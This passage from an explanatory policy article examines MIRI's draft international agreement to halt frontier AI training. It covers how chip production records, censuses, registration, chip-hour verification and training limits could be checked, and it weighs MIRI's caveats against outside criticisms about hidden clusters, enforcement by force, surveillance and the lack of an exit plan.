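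| Reversible (four) | Tampering with monitors, company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgments, but they support starting with hardware records even while governments refuse inspections. A government can decide to accept inspectors in a day, but it may never find chips resold several times without records.

The theft of a dangerous model would be the worst loss, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The largest open models have about one terabyte of weights, according to Barnett. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run a stolen model of that size, and MIRI's draft would leave a cluster that small unmonitored.

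### How to tell whether each step is done

An inspector could apply a different test at each step:

| Step | Sign that it is done | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | Wafer, memory and packaging records imply the same number of chips | A plant receives more memory than its declared chips could use |
| Census | Too few chips are missing for a violation | The number missing grows from one count to the next |
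| Registration | Every sampled chip is in the registry, and every sampled entry leads to a chip | A chip has no entry, or two chips have the same number |
| Consolidation | Searches find no covered cluster outside declared sites | A building has a high, steady power load that nobody can explain |
| Chip-use checks | Unverified computing time is too short for a banned run | Rerunning declared work gives different results |
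| Training limits | Models trained within the limits stop becoming more capable | A new model matches older ones that took ten times as much computation |

The production test compares the memory a packaging plant receives with the chips it declares. Suppose a plant receives eight million stacks of memory, puts eight in each chip and declares 900,000 chips. It should have 800,000 stacks left. If they are not in its warehouse, the plant may have made 100,000 undeclared chips. Inspectors should settle that before starting the census, because undeclared chips would be missing from the production total and nobody would know to look for them.

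No chip census could be accurate enough for a limit as low as MIRI's, because about 160 H100s, or 0.0003% of a stock of 50 million, can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. MIRI would supplement the count with intelligence gathering, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. It would also allow up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country every year, with access within 24 hours. But these inspections need the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

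The test for chip use is also demanding. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of their chips' work and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

**unverified chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours that inspectors have verified**

On MIRI's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to verify more than 99.6% of them to rule out one such run. If they verified only 95%, the unverified time would be enough for about a dozen banned runs, and a strict inspector would have to order the chips switched off.

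Slow links would help only if the groups were small. A group of 128 H100s, the size Scher and Thiergart propose, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months, while a group of 16 would need two years. An agreement with MIRI's training limit would therefore need much smaller groups, a higher limit or better ways to check the chips' work.

### MIRI's caveats and outside criticism

MIRI admits that the political will for its agreement does not exist, but argues that many policies lack support until a crisis, public pressure or better understanding of the danger changes governments' minds. Domestic tracking and secure channels, as steps toward the agreement, are meant to give governments something useful to do in the meantime.

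Technical change may be harder to overcome. In November 2025, MIRI thought its plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new methods could weaken it. The draft permits most inference because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic describes a trend towards systems that could design their own successors. If approved models could do such research, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training.

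The research rules have a similar weakness. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Interviews would reveal less if AI systems did the research. Governments would also have to decide which research to ban, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* takes no position on that.

Koopmanschap and Barten's work suggests that searches would miss hidden chip clusters much larger than MIRI's threshold. MIRI partly agrees, since it expects clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. It accepts this difficulty because a higher threshold would let owners train more powerful models without inspection. The draft agreement would probably work best against large projects and offer much weaker assurance about small secret ones.

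Another objection is that members could enforce the agreement, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. MIRI argues that states already act against grave threats and that written rules would make the use of force more limited and predictable. But a government acting on faulty intelligence could start a war over chips that were doing permitted work.

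MIRI also concedes that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. It considers the alternative worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could gain far more power than these rules would give a government. That argument depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it unlikely would see the rules as giving up a lot of privacy and scientific freedom for little benefit.

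People who share MIRI's fears disagree about how the halt should end. Some would prefer slow, supervised progress to a decades-long halt followed by a sudden advance, and they object that the draft agreement has no exit plan. Defenders of the draft answer that the Executive Council could relax the limits gradually. MIRI suggests conditions for this, including years of successful research on making AI reliably pursue its designers' goals and broad agreement that the methods work. It does not say how much success would be enough, so the United States and China would have to agree on that later, and either could keep the halt in place.
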